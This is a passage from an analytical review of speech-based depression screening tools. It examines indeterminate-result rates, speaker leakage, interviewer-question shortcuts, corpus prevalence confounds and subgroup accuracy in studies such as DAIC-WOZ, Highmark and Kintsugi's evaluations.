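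Another example in the documentation maximizes specificity while keeping sensitivity at or above 80% and allowing up to 35% of people to be indeterminate. Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, uses the same 35% in her presentation *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*. She argues on one slide that clinics screen for depression at less than 4% of primary care visits, so a tool that gives a result to 65% of people would increase usable screening 15-fold. The FDA's announcement of a Digital Health Advisory Committee meeting, *November 6, 2025* (2025), lists her slides under the open public hearing, so they represent the company's position and not the regulator's.

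Chang is right that an imperfect test can help people whom nobody now screens. But the 15-fold figure compares a tool used at every visit with a questionnaire used at almost none. By the same arithmetic, giving everyone the PHQ-9 would be a 25-fold increase. The figure also counts every positive or negative result as usable, including the wrong ones. The tool's advantage therefore depends on clinics running it at visits where they won't hand out a questionnaire. They may do so, since it takes little time, but that leaves the question of who will follow up the third of patients without a result.

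The main outcome of Kintsugi's pivotal study, which compares the tool with SCID-5 interviews, also excludes patients for whom the tool gives no result. According to the study's registry entry, the lower confidence bounds of sensitivity and specificity must reach 70% among the remaining patients. The share without a result is a secondary outcome with no stated maximum. The main analysis uses diagnoses of "high diagnostic confidence", while a secondary analysis covers all adjudicated cases, so the main analysis presumably omits people about whom the clinicians were unsure. If so, it leaves out cases that are difficult to classify by machine as well as those that are difficult to diagnose by interview. The study also excludes heavy smokers and people with voice disorders that affect their speech, which is reasonable in an early test but means the results won't apply to them.

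### When it is right to abstain

Reporting some results as indeterminate is still legitimate. If a classifier is no better than chance for a fifth of people, their results should be marked as indeterminate. Forcing a positive or negative result for everyone would produce several hundred more wrong results in a group the size of the *Annals* evaluation set, and these would look as trustworthy as the rest.

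Machine learning researchers call this selective classification, and Riad tried it on speech before the *Annals* study appeared. His program gave no answer when the probability it assigned to the most likely answer fell below a set limit. Moving that limit changes the coverage, which is the share of people who get an answer, and the risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under a plot of risk against coverage is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower area is better and 0 is perfect.

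The best result was an area of 0.28, for depression measured with the Beck Depression Inventory, another self-report questionnaire. Riad calls this a great performance, but if risk in the paper means the plain error rate, it is only slightly better than the result for a program that classified everyone as below the Beck cut-off and abstained at random. Of the 131 people in the test set, 42 were above the cut-off, so that program would be wrong about 32% of the time at every level of coverage, for an area of 0.32. The comparison is a little harsh, since such a program finds no cases and the area counts missed cases and false alarms equally. But with 131 people, the low-coverage end of the curve is based on only a couple of dozen speakers, and the other questionnaires gave weaker results.

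Riad's curve has an advantage over a single pair of percentages because it shows how many more cases go unanswered as accuracy increases. Another approach is to set the required accuracy in advance. Mass General Brigham's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) describes a framework by Young-Tak Kim and Synho Do for judging medical AI against preset reliability targets for ruling a condition in or out. A clinic might decide, for example, that at most 5% of the people it clears can have depression. The study then measures the share of people left undecided under that target, so the developer can't adjust that share to improve the headline result.

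### What to report

A study that classifies people as flagged, indeterminate or cleared should report how many in each group did and did not have the condition according to the reference standard. From these six counts, readers can calculate sensitivity and specificity with the indeterminate people left out, counted as errors or sent for follow-up, without reconstructing the counts from rounded percentages or guessing the prevalence in the indeterminate group. The abstract should give the indeterminate rate alongside sensitivity and specificity, because many readers will read no further.

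The study should also describe the people in the uncertain band, including their age, sex and questionnaire totals, as the *Annals* supplement does. If depressed people fall in the band more often than others, leaving them out hides missed cases. If one group of patients falls in it more often, the tool is less useful to that group, even when its published accuracy looks the same across groups. For each unusable recording, the study should give the reason for exclusion and the person's questionnaire score, if they completed it. Riad excluded 285 of the 1,150 people who agreed to take part (25%) because a recording, questionnaire answer or demographic detail was missing, but doesn't report how many were missing each.

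Outsiders can do part of this work for the released Kintsugi model. They can use the validation recordings in *dam-dataset* to set a score band, then apply it to the test recordings and see whose scores fall inside it.

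## Leaked speakers and other shortcuts in test data

AUROC, sensitivity and specificity predict how a model will perform in a clinic only if the test recordings contain no clues that new patients' recordings would lack. Much of the published research does not meet this condition. Some researchers trained and tested their models on different clips of the same people. Others gave their models the interviewer's words, which were responses to what the participant had just said. Either mistake can give a model excellent scores even when it would be useless for a new patient.

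### The DAIC interviews

Most of the evidence on these faults comes from one collection, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC). Its best-known part, DAIC-WOZ, contains interviews with 189 people, both US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. "WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz, because a hidden person controlled the animated interviewer, Ellie, by choosing her lines from a list of 191. These included questions, follow-ups such as "could you tell me more about that?" and short reactions such as "that's great". Participants also completed the PHQ-8, and the 56 who scored 10 or more count as depressed. The official split has 107 people for training, 35 for development (or validation) and 47 for testing.

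An extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 people, split into groups of 163, 56 and 56. In the added interviews, software ran Ellie without a hidden operator. The SIGMA results described earlier come from E-DAIC's official test set.

Much of the literature depends on these few hundred people. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that 73 of 129 results on detecting depression from language used DAIC or a dataset derived from it. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) report that the count in the published 2026 version of that paper is 73 of 131.

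The data also contain errors. In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) left out ten sessions with known faults, such as transcripts out of sync with the audio, missing questions and a label that contradicted the PHQ-8 total.

### How a model can recognise the speaker

A neural network needs far more than 189 examples, so researchers usually cut each interview into segments and give every segment the speaker's label. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, got 6,545 segments from DAIC-WOZ this way, about 35 per person. If researchers then put a random 80% of the segments in the training set, practically everyone in the test set will be in the training set too. With this overlap, called speaker leakage, a model can learn which voices belong to depressed people, recognise a voice in the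 test set and repeat its label. The model can't do this for a new patient, because it has no earlier label to repeat.

Yeh and colleagues measured the effect of speaker overlap in a controlled experiment. They set aside 38 people and split each person's segments in half. One half, 714 segments in total, was the test set for every model. They built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. The first contained only segments from the other 151 people. In the second, they replaced 714 of those segments with the unused halves from the 38 test speakers. Because the test segments and the amount of training data are the same, any large difference in accuracy must come from the overlap.

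| Model | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, overlapping speakers | Speakers correctly identified, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, mostly unchanged | 54.1% | 76.8% | 95.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0, retrained for depression | 58.7% | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| The same, trained to hide the speaker's identity | 62.4% | 94.8% | 67.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0, retrained, using all its layers | 70.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
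| XLS-R with hand-picked features, retrained | 58.7% | 67.0% | 4.6% |

The retrained wav2vec model's 58.7% is only about four points above the accuracy a program could reach by giving every segment the same label. One version of the XLS-R model, not shown in the table, had an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1-score of 0.7077 with both training sets. A program would get the same figures by giving all 714 segments one label, if 391 of them had that label.

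The test set has only 38 speakers, so the accuracies for new speakers are imprecise, and the difference between 58.7% and 70.3% may be partly due to chance. The 39-point jump from 58.7% to 97.7% is much harder to explain by chance, because both figures come from the same segments.

The last column suggests that the models gained from the overlap by recognizing speakers. Those that gained most could also tell the 38 speakers apart, while XLS-R's accuracy at identifying them was close to the 2.6% expected from guessing, and it gained only 8 points. But each person's segments all come from one session, so they share a microphone, a room and often a topic as well as a voice. Some of the gain attributed to "speaker leakage" therefore probably comes from recognizing the recording.

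Training a model to hide the speaker's identity was a poor remedy for speaker leakage. It reduced correct speaker identifications from 91% to 67%, but accuracy was still 95% when the same speakers appeared in the training and test data, compared with 62% when the test speakers were new.

Yeh and colleagues compare the overlapping condition to a returning patient, whose old recordings the clinic already has. The comparison is too favorable to the models, because each participant gave one interview and has one label, whereas a returning patient may have recovered or relapsed. A model that repeated the old label would score very well in this experiment but miss the change a clinic wants to detect.

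### How much leakage adds, and how common it is

Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, measured how leaked speakers affect AUROC. They used a simple classifier on the output of the speech network WavLM, first with each person in only one set and then with segments split at random, so the same person could be in both sets. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.933 on MODMA, a set of Mandarin interviews, and from 0.643 to 0.888 on E-DAIC. They also tested a subtler leak, using the test data to put the features on a common scale, but it changed the F1-score by less than 0.001.

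The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The segments were three seconds long and overlapped by half, so a random split put near-copies of many test segments in the training set, and some of the increase may come from these copies. The leak-free scores also vary between experiments. In another experiment with the same kind of classifier and the same layer of WavLM, Pattanayak and colleagues report leak-free AUROCs of 0.538 for Mandarin and 0.785 for English. They warn against comparing results between their tables, but if 0.785 is the better estimate for English, leakage added about 0.10 rather than 0.25.

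Leakage can also make the model itself worse. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*, trained a network to predict PHQ-8 totals from DAIC-WOZ audio and kept a fifth of the participants out of both training and validation. When the training and validation sets shared speakers, the average validation error fell from 4.98 points to 3.60, but the error on the held-out participants rose from 5.00 to 5.37. Training was meant to stop when the validation error stopped improving, but recognising speakers kept that error falling, so training continued and the network overfitted.

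The effect was smaller for transcripts, where leakage cut the average validation error from 4.76 to 4.51, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes sense, since a voice identifies a person better than a few sentences do.

Danylenko and Unold also reviewed 66 papers that predicted depression severity from DAIC-WOZ. They confirmed leakage in 6 and couldn't rule it out in another 16 because the descriptions were too vague, so the share with leakage is between 9% and 33%. That share may be different in other speech research, but leakage isn't confined to DAIC. Pattanayak and colleagues found it in the published code for a master's thesis that reported an F1-score of about 0.95 on Mandarin interviews.

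The Kintsugi model's data may also have a small leak, because the numbers of people in its three sets add up to 686 more than the stated total. Abramenko and colleagues don't explain the difference. The numbers of recordings do add up, to 64,828, as they would if each recording were in one set but 686 people had recordings in two. A simple mistake is also plausible, because the abstract gives a third figure, "more than 23,000 subjects", which fits only the training set.

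In the worst case, all 686 people were in both the training and test sets and the model classified every one of them correctly. Sensitivity and specificity, both reported as 71%, would then be about 67% for the other test speakers. This is a rough calculation, and the real effect is probably much smaller or zero. The former Kintsugi team could determine the actual overlap by comparing the three lists of speakers.

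### The interviewer's questions

Ellie's operator, like a clinician in a SCID-5 interview, chose follow-up questions based on the participant's answers. If a participant mentioned a diagnosis of depression, Ellie might ask how long ago it was and whether the participant still went to therapy. A model can therefore identify many of the depressed participants from Ellie's questions alone.

*DAIC-WOZ* (Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) showed this by using only one side of the conversation to train Longformer (a language model for long documents) and a graph network that relies on keywords. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to the official test sets and to ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls. The table gives macro-average F1-scores, with the first two rows from the 2024 study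 and the rest from the 2026 one.

| Interviews | Model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, 35 development interviews | Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| DAIC-WOZ, 35 development interviews | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, 47 test interviews | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, 47 test interviews | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, 56 test interviews | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |
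| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Models that received nothing the participant said scored 0.84 and 0.88 on the development interviews, where labelling everyone healthy would score 0.40. Burdisso and colleagues raised the score to 0.90 by flagging a person only when both graph networks did. This was the highest score reported until then for DAIC-WOZ using text alone.

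The clue was in the second half of the interview, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. Longformer scored 0.84 using only her lines from that half, the same as with the whole interview, but 0.60 using only those from the first half. In one interview, the graph network relied on just four of her questions.

This shortcut would be especially harmful in screening. The follow-up questions reveal an earlier diagnosis or treatment, while the PHQ-8 covers symptoms from the past two weeks. Screening is also meant to find people without a diagnosis, and Ellie would have no reason to ask them these follow-up questions.

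The results on the test interviews are much less dramatic. The graph network's score from Ellie's words fell from 0.88 to 0.62, and Longformer did better with the participant's words. Tuning is probably one reason. Burdisso and colleagues tried 100 settings for each model and kept the best, apparently judging them on the same 35 development interviews because the test labels weren't public. That would inflate the scores for both speakers. When Watawana and colleagues repeated the Longformer comparison on the development interviews, the interviewer's lead shrank from 12 points to 2. That Ellie's words contain a clue is therefore well established, but not that they are generally more useful than the participant's.

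The ANDROIDS result is the most extreme and the hardest to explain, because the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. They may have spoken differently to people they knew were patients. Errors in the automatic transcripts are another possible explanation. Watawana and colleagues obtained the interviewer's side by transcribing the gaps between the participant's turns. One of their E-DAIC excerpts attributes "Thanks for watching!" to Ellie, but the transcription software presumably invented the phrase during a silence. If such phrases appear wherever a participant pauses, an "interviewer-only" model could be using the pauses, which may be a real sign of depression.

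In the review by Danylenko and Unold, 28 of the 66 papers included the interviewer's words, and another 17 didn't make clear whether they did. Deleting those words helps but may not remove the clue entirely, because participants repeat questions before answering them and automatic transcripts mix up speakers. In another E-DAIC excerpt, the question "why did you stop", which is clearly Ellie's, appears as the participant's speech.

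Timing might also leak information about the interviewer, Ellie. Kang and colleagues excluded Ellie's words from their text model but added 24 timing measures, such as the delay before each answer. Several measure the length of Ellie's turns, so a series of short follow-up questions could still affect the prediction. The combined system reached a macro-average F1 of 0.804 on the development interviews and 0.669 on the test interviews. Removing the measures of Ellie's turns would show whether they contributed to these results.

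### Four tests of the benchmark results

Ishikawa and Duke looked for further weaknesses with four tests, three of them mainly on E-DAIC. They first measured performance without the official split by training a model on 274 people, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for all 275. Their best system combined a trained text model with a depression probability from the general-purpose language model GPT-OSS. It reached a macro-average F1 of 0.723, with a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 82% calculated from the published counts.

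GPT-OSS received no training on these interviews, yet its probability alone had an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.768 for the combined system and 0.647 for the trained text model. Training on a few hundred people seems to have added little to the ranking. GPT-OSS read the whole conversation, including Ellie's side, and a capable language model can work out why an interviewer is asking about therapy even if, as Ishikawa and Duke rightly point out, it couldn't have learned from E-DAIC's labels which questions go with depression.

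Ishikawa and Duke next tested the rankings that researchers use to claim that one method beats another. They built 96 models and ranked them twice, by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test set and by performance on the 56 people in it. The best model in cross-validation came 20th on the test set, and the best model on the test set had come 41st in cross-validation. When they repeatedly resampled the 56 test participants, the top model stayed first in only 32% of the resamples. A new method that leads by a few points on this test set may therefore suit these 56 people without being better in general.

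They also tested two published systems, which score about 0.95 on their own datasets, on other datasets without retraining. The AUROC of a model built on Chinese interviews fell from 0.98 to 0.67 on MODMA, which is also in Chinese. On E-DAIC, that model and the combined speech-and-text system built on ANDROIDS both had a macro-average F1 of 0.238, the same score as labelling all 275 people depressed. A change of language explains some of this failure, but not the drop between the two Chinese datasets.

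The final test examined what the text and audio models respond to. A smaller version of GPT-OSS rated how directly passages from each interview dealt with depression. Ishikawa and Duke then compared the models' scores for each participant on symptom-heavy and symptom-light passages. The text model's average predicted probability of depression was 0.42 higher on the symptom-heavy passages, while the audio model's barely changed (−0.004).

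The text model evidently reacts to open talk about symptoms. This isn't a fault in itself, since a psychiatrist would listen for the same thing, but good results on interviews about mental health may not carry over to speech about other topics, such as a holiday. The pooled results of Fisher and colleagues are consistent with this. Accuracy averaged 84% for structured clinical interviews and 75% for answers to open questions, though those studies differed in other ways too.

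The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. One language model chose the passages because they sounded depressed, so it's unsurprising that another text model scored them higher. The test also doesn't show whether the text model is worse at separating depressed from healthy people on passages that mention few symptoms. The audio model's steady score could mean that it picks up a lasting quality of the voice, or that it picks up very little.

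### Voice and words in audio models

Other results from DAIC suggest that its audio adds little. Swapping the audio between participants didn't change SIGMA's predictions. When Kang and colleagues tuned the weights for audio, words and timing on the development interviews, audio got a weight of zero. But these datasets are small, and a weak signal in the voice could easily go unnoticed.

The voice-cloning test by Abramenko and colleagues, described at the start, is better evidence. Clones made from 590 recordings all read the same passage, so the model could no longer use differences in wording.

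| Recording | Sensitivity and specificity where equal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 70.3% | 0.79 |
| Clones reading *Frankenstein* | 61.9% | 0.69 |
| Clones reading *1984* | 61.8% | 0.67 |

The remaining performance is unlikely to be due to chance. If 40% of the recordings came from depressed people, the 95% interval around 0.69 would run from about 0.65 to 0.73, well above 0.5. Under the equal-spread model used earlier, the clones preserved roughly 55% to 60% of the distance between the average case and the average non-case.

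The remaining signal could still come from something other than depression. Besides clues to age and sex, a clone may keep the speaker's accent and some of the microphone's effect on the sound, all of which could be related to PHQ-9 totals. Cloning may also have removed real signs of depression, because the software set the pauses and reading speed and may not have copied a depressed person's slow, hesitant speech. The test could therefore overestimate or underestimate the role of the voice.

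It does contradict the paper's description of the model as working "without reliance on linguistic content", and Abramenko and colleagues conclude from the drop that linguistic cues contribute "substantially". That is to be expected, since half of the model imitates a text model. The other half may use words as well, because it is built on Whisper, a network designed for transcription. In the early comparison of speech networks, a version of Whisper no larger than the two speaker-recognition networks had an AUROC of 0.668, against 0.640 for the better of those two. But Whisper's developers had trained it on over 100 times as much speech, so this doesn't prove that words made the difference.

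A clinic would therefore be wrong to tell patients that the software ignores what they say, or to expect the published accuracy after replacing free speech with a standard reading passage.

A second cloning test would help measure the role of words directly. Researchers could have one synthetic voice read the transcripts of all 590 recordings, so that only the words differed. An AUROC of about 0.5 would mean that the model depends on the speaker's voice, while one near 0.747, the separate text model's score, would mean that words alone explain most of the performance.

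### Checks for each fault

Researchers can run most of the following checks on data they already have.

| Possible fault | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The same people are in the training and test sets | Count the people in each set and overall, and compare voices between sets | The counts don't add up, or voices match |
| The validation set shares speakers with the training set | Test on a third group of people | The error is much larger in the third group |
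| The interviewer's questions give away the answer | Train a model on the interviewer's side alone | It does better than giving everyone the same label |
| A text model depends on open talk about symptoms or treatment | Remove those passages and recalculate the AUROC | The AUROC drops sharply |
| An audio model uses words | Have one synthetic voice read all the transcripts | The AUROC stays well above 0.5 |
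| An audio model uses age or sex | Calculate the AUROC among people of the same sex and similar age | It is clearly lower than the overall AUROC |
| The best model was lucky | Resample the test participants and rank the models again | The winner often loses first place |

Comparing voices is worthwhile when people enrol online, because someone who signs up twice under different names will appear as two participants.

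Outsiders can rarely run these checks. Only 10 of the 66 papers that Danylenko and Unold reviewed had public code, and only 20 reported results on a separate test set. The other 46 relied on validation data, where a model can score well by recognising speakers instead of detecting depression.

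## How results change with the dataset and the people tested

A model can still fail on people from elsewhere even if no speaker appears in both the training and test data and it can't rely on clues from the interviewer. Test recordings usually share their recruitment drive, question and type of equipment with the training recordings, and a clinic's recordings may differ in all three. A clinic therefore learns more from a result when the test data differ more from the training data.

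| Kind of test | What is new | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of clips | The clips | Often the speakers, plus everything below |
| Blind set from the same source | The speakers | Recruitment, task, equipment and language |
| New site | Speakers, recruitment and equipment | Language, and often the type of conversation |
| New language or task | Nearly everything | The condition, if the labels are comparable |

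Random splits let a model recognise speakers, so their results give little evidence of how it will perform on new patients. External validation means testing a fixed model on people recruited separately from those used to build it, and it requires at least a new site.

### A blind test at one insurer

The Highmark study is the best example of a blind test within one source. Karlin and colleagues started with 2,626 case management calls recorded between January 2019 and January 2023. Of these, 2,083 had answers to all of the first eight PHQ-9 questions. The researchers removed 76 more, including voicemails and calls with minors, which left 2,007 calls, each with a different member. The calls were made by 46 case managers.

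The researchers then randomly divided the calls into two sets with a similar mix of severity. Ellipsis Health used 1,336 calls to tune its existing model and to decide how much weight to give the voice and the transcript. It received the other 671 calls without their questionnaire scores.

| PHQ-8 cut-off | AUROC, development | AUROC, blind | Matched figure, development | Matched figure, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
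| 5 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 73% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 75% | 72% |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 74% | 72% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 76% | 72% |

At the usual cut-off of 10, AUROC fell by only 0.02. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.02 for that difference, so it could easily be chance. Tuning on the development calls evidently did not overfit the model to them. (The study's abstract gives a range of 0.79 to 0.83 for both sets, which leaves out the 0.85.)

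The blind calls resembled the development calls in many ways. About a third of the case managers had made 20 or more calls each, so a random division would have put many case managers in both sets. The transcript model also used the case manager's side of the conversation. Annotators had cut the questionnaire passages, but the case manager had heard the answers, and what she said later in the call could reflect them, for example if she suggested a therapist. Karlin and colleagues acknowledge that errors in separating the two speakers affected the removal of questionnaire content, so some answers may also have remained. These clues won't exist where nobody asks the questions. Testing the model only on the part of each call before the questionnaire would show how much they matter.

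The blind set included 110 calls with medical and surgical case managers, which are closer to the setting where screening would be most useful. The model's average error was 4.4 points on these calls and 4.0 on the behavioural health calls. There was no such gap in the development calls, so the difference may be due to chance.

An earlier Ellipsis language model had an AUROC of 0.828 on answers given to an app, so the company's approach seems to work about equally well in two quite different settings. At Highmark, though, the company had over a thousand labelled local calls for tuning the model. Karlin and colleagues don't report how the model performed before tuning, which an insurer or clinic without such data would want to know.

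### A new site in the same language

Results fall much further when researchers test a model on another team's recordings without retraining it. The text model built on Chinese interviews had an AUROC of 0.98, which fell to 0.67 on MODMA. It did even worse when Ishikawa and Duke tested it on PDCH, a set of 62 Chinese consultations scored for severity on the standard Hamilton scale for depression. AUROC was 0.56, 0.44 or 0.42, depending on the Hamilton cut-off. With so few people, none of these scores is distinguishable from guessing.

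The model's threshold failed as well as its ranking. On E-DAIC it had labelled everyone depressed, but its three F1-scores on PDCH are exactly what a program would get by labelling all 62 people not depressed (a calculation from the published scores).

These two failures need different remedies. If a model still ranks people well at a new site but scores everyone too low, the clinic can move the threshold after collecting some labelled recordings of its own. If the model can no longer rank people, no threshold will help. Moving the threshold may be worth trying on MODMA, where the model gave all 36 people the same label but ranked them with an AUROC of 0.67. However, that estimate is very imprecise, and its 95% interval includes 0.5.

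The speech-and-text system built on Italian interviews varied even more across datasets. Its audio part had an AUROC of 0.77 on the Chinese interviews used to build the text model, 0.63 on PDCH, 0.52 on E-DAIC and 0.48 on MODMA. Three of these four sets are in Chinese, so a change of language can't explain the spread. The text part scored 0.29 on the first set, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but it uses a network trained on Italian, and Ishikawa and Duke rightly warn against reading much into its scores on Chinese.

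### Five corpora in three languages

Many research groups pool several small corpora to get enough data. In *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection*, Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026) examined how pooling affects results, using 590 speakers from five corpora.

| Corpus | Language and task | People | Cases | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | Italian, reading a passage | 112 | 58 | 52% |
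| DAIC-WOZ | English, interview | 141 | 41 | 29% |
| EATD | Mandarin, set questions | 162 | 30 | 19% |
| MPDD, older people | Mandarin, interview | 87 | 11 | 13% |
| MPDD, young people | Mandarin, reading and self-introduction | 88 | 10 | 11% |

They turned each person's speech into numbers in six ways. One used eGeMAPS, a standard set of 88 acoustic features, and the other five used pretrained speech networks. A simple classifier then predicted depression from these numbers.

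Polak and colleagues tested each version in two ways. In the pooled test, they combined all 590 speakers, trained on four fifths of them and tested on the rest, so no speaker was in both sets. In the harder test, they trained on four corpora and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on each corpus once.

| Speech features | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, corpus left out |
|---|---|---|
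| eGeMAPS | 0.629 | 0.475 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.675 | 0.467 |
| WavLM-Base+ | 0.680 | 0.472 |
| HuBERT | 0.665 | 0.456 |
| XLS-R | 0.725 | 0.434 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.681 | 0.461 |

Every version scored above chance in the pooled test but below 0.5 on a corpus left out of training. What the classifiers learned from four corpora did not help them on the fifth. XLS-R had the best pooled result and the worst result on a left-out corpus, so a researcher choosing by pooled score would have picked the network that transferred worst.

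### What the corpus alone gives away

Even when speakers are kept separate, a model can detect depression fairly well just by identifying which corpus a recording came from, if half the people in one corpus are depressed and a tenth in another. A classifier using the same speech features identified the right corpus for 97.5% to 99.8% of people, while always guessing the largest corpus would have been right for 27.5%.

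Polak and colleagues derived a formula for how far this shortcut could go. Imagine a program that ignores speech and gives everyone a score equal to the prevalence in their corpus. Its AUROC is

AUROC (corpus only) = (W + T/2) / (P × N)

P is the number of cases and N the number of non-cases, so there are P × N pairs. W is the number of pairs in which the case comes from a corpus with a higher prevalence than the non-case's corpus. The program ranks these pairs correctly. T is the number of pairs with equal scores, mainly those in which both people come from the same corpus. Each tied pair counts as half, as in any AUROC.

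ANDROIDS has 58 cases and 54 non-cases, and EATD has 30 cases and 132 non-cases. Together, the two datasets have 88 cases and 186 non-cases, which make 16,368 pairs of one case and one non-case.

| Case from | Non-case from | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | EATD | 58 × 132 = 7,656 | Correct |
| ANDROIDS | ANDROIDS | 58 × 54 = 3,132 | Tie |
| EATD | EATD | 30 × 132 = 3,960 | Tie |
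| EATD | ANDROIDS | 30 × 54 = 1,620 | Wrong |

The AUROC is (7,656 + 7,092/2) / 16,368, or 0.68. A program that detected only whether a recording was in Italian or Mandarin would therefore get a score that many papers would report as promising.

For all five corpora, the formula gives 0.697, higher than five of the six pooled results. This doesn't show that the speech models relied only on the shortcut. Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting the corpus-only figure from a model's AUROC, because that figure measures how much information the corpus carries, not how much of it a given model uses.

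### Two tests of the shortcut

To test whether the models did use it, Polak and colleagues shuffled the depression labels within each corpus. This kept each corpus's prevalence the same but removed any link between the labels and how a person sounded. If pooled testing still gave better results than testing on a left-out corpus, signs of depression could not be the reason.

| Corpora | People | Corpus-only AUROC | Pooled advantage with shuffled labels |
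|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mandarin | 337 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| The same plus DAIC-WOZ | 478 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| All five | 590 | 0.697 | 0.060 |

The advantage grew with the corpus-only AUROC, as expected if the models were exploiting prevalence. But the comparison has only three rows, each containing the one before, so Polak and colleagues claim only that the two measures rise in the same order. The advantage of 0.060 is less than a third of the gap the speech networks showed with the real labels. Part of that gap may come from genuine signs of depression that differ between corpora, and part from the two tests weighting the training data differently.

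Their other experiment removed the differences in prevalence by dropping people from each corpus until about 19% of those left were cases. This cut the corpus-only AUROC to 0.501. The gap between pooled and left-out results shrank from 0.206 to 0.023 for WavLM-Base and went from 0.113 to −0.032 for eGeMAPS. (The eGeMAPS gap was 0.154 in the main comparison, which was a separate analysis.) Dropping the same number of people without changing the prevalences made almost no difference, so the smaller sample wasn't the cause.

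This suggests that prevalence explains most of the gap, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, the intervals are wide (−0.067 to 0.115 for WavLM-Base), so a fair-sized gap could remain. Second, the procedure changed more than prevalence. Reducing prevalence in ANDROIDS from 52% to 19% meant removing about 45 of its 58 cases, as calculated from the published counts. ANDROIDS cases had clinical diagnoses, whereas the other corpora used questionnaire cut-offs, so they may have been the easiest to detect. Removing them could lower the pooled result for a reason unrelated to the shortcut.

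The shortcut's existence is well established, but its size is uncertain. Polak and colleagues also used simple classifiers on unmodified networks, so a system fully trained to detect depression might behave differently. Reweighting the training data, which keeps every participant, halved the gap for eGeMAPS but barely changed it for WavLM-Base.

A company could have the same problem with its own data. If it trained a model on recordings from a psychiatric hospital and a health insurer, the model could learn to tell a hospital microphone from a telephone line. Calculating AUROC separately within each source prevents this from raising the score, since both people in every pair then come from the same source.

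### From English to Mandarin

Classifiers trained in one language can also perform poorly in another. Mandarin uses pitch to tell words apart, and Pattanayak and colleagues suggest that this may hide the flat intonation that English models treat as a sign of depression. They trained five classifiers on English interviews and tested them on ten Mandarin speakers, five of them depressed. With the smaller WavLM network, three of the classifiers classified all ten speakers as not depressed. A fourth correctly identified one of the five depressed speakers, and the fifth identified three but also wrongly flagged three of the five healthy speakers.

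Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Language may not be the cause, because a simple classifier trained on Mandarin did hardly better than guessing on the same recordings (AUROC 0.538).

### Groups of people work like corpora

Men and women sound different and have different rates of depression, so sex can act as a shortcut in the same way as a corpus, and so can age. *DEPAC* (2023), which describes a corpus for detecting depression and anxiety from speech, reports that a model given only people's demographic details predicted their PHQ-8 totals more accurately than models using the sound of their speech or their words. A speech model that only inferred demographics from the voice might therefore appear to detect depression.

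Goria, Polle and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Confounding Biases*, say that speech studies overstate their accuracy partly because they rely on overall performance figures. The remedy is again to calculate AUROC within each group. The more the base rates differ between women and men, the more sex alone can add to the overall AUROC. In the Kintsugi study in *Annals of Family Medicine*, the widths of the published intervals imply that about 48% of the women and 37% of the men who got a result had reached the PHQ-9 cut-off. Applying the formula to the sexes instead of corpora gives an AUROC of 0.55, so sex alone is a weak predictor, though it can still have a large effect on who gets flagged.

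### Men and women in the *Annals* study

*Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* gives sensitivity and specificity for eight groups. The last column of the table uses the equal-spread normal model to estimate the matched figure each group would have with its own threshold.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated matched figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% | 72% |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% | 73% |
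| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% | 72% |
| 60 or over | 63.4% | 86.8% | 77% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Black or African American | 72.4% | 75.9% | 74% |
| Hispanic or Latine | 80.3% | 68.6% | 75% |
| White | 70.7% | 72.8% | 72% |

Among people who had reached the cut-off, the tool missed 41% of the men and 26% of the women. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the training set included too few men (27%) and that the tool may need better training to recognise depression in men. They also mention that an algorithm might wrongly associate a masculine voice with a lower likelihood of depression.

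The tool's specificity was 84% for men and 69% for women. This supports the idea about masculine voices, because a tool that was simply worse at detecting depression in men should do no better on healthy men than on healthy women.

Under the normal model, the distance d between cases and non-cases is the sum of the normal scores for sensitivity and specificity. This is 0.64 + 0.49, or about 1.14, for women and 0.24 + 0.99, or 1.23, for men. The difference of about 0.09 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.11, so the tool separated depressed from healthy people about equally well in both sexes.

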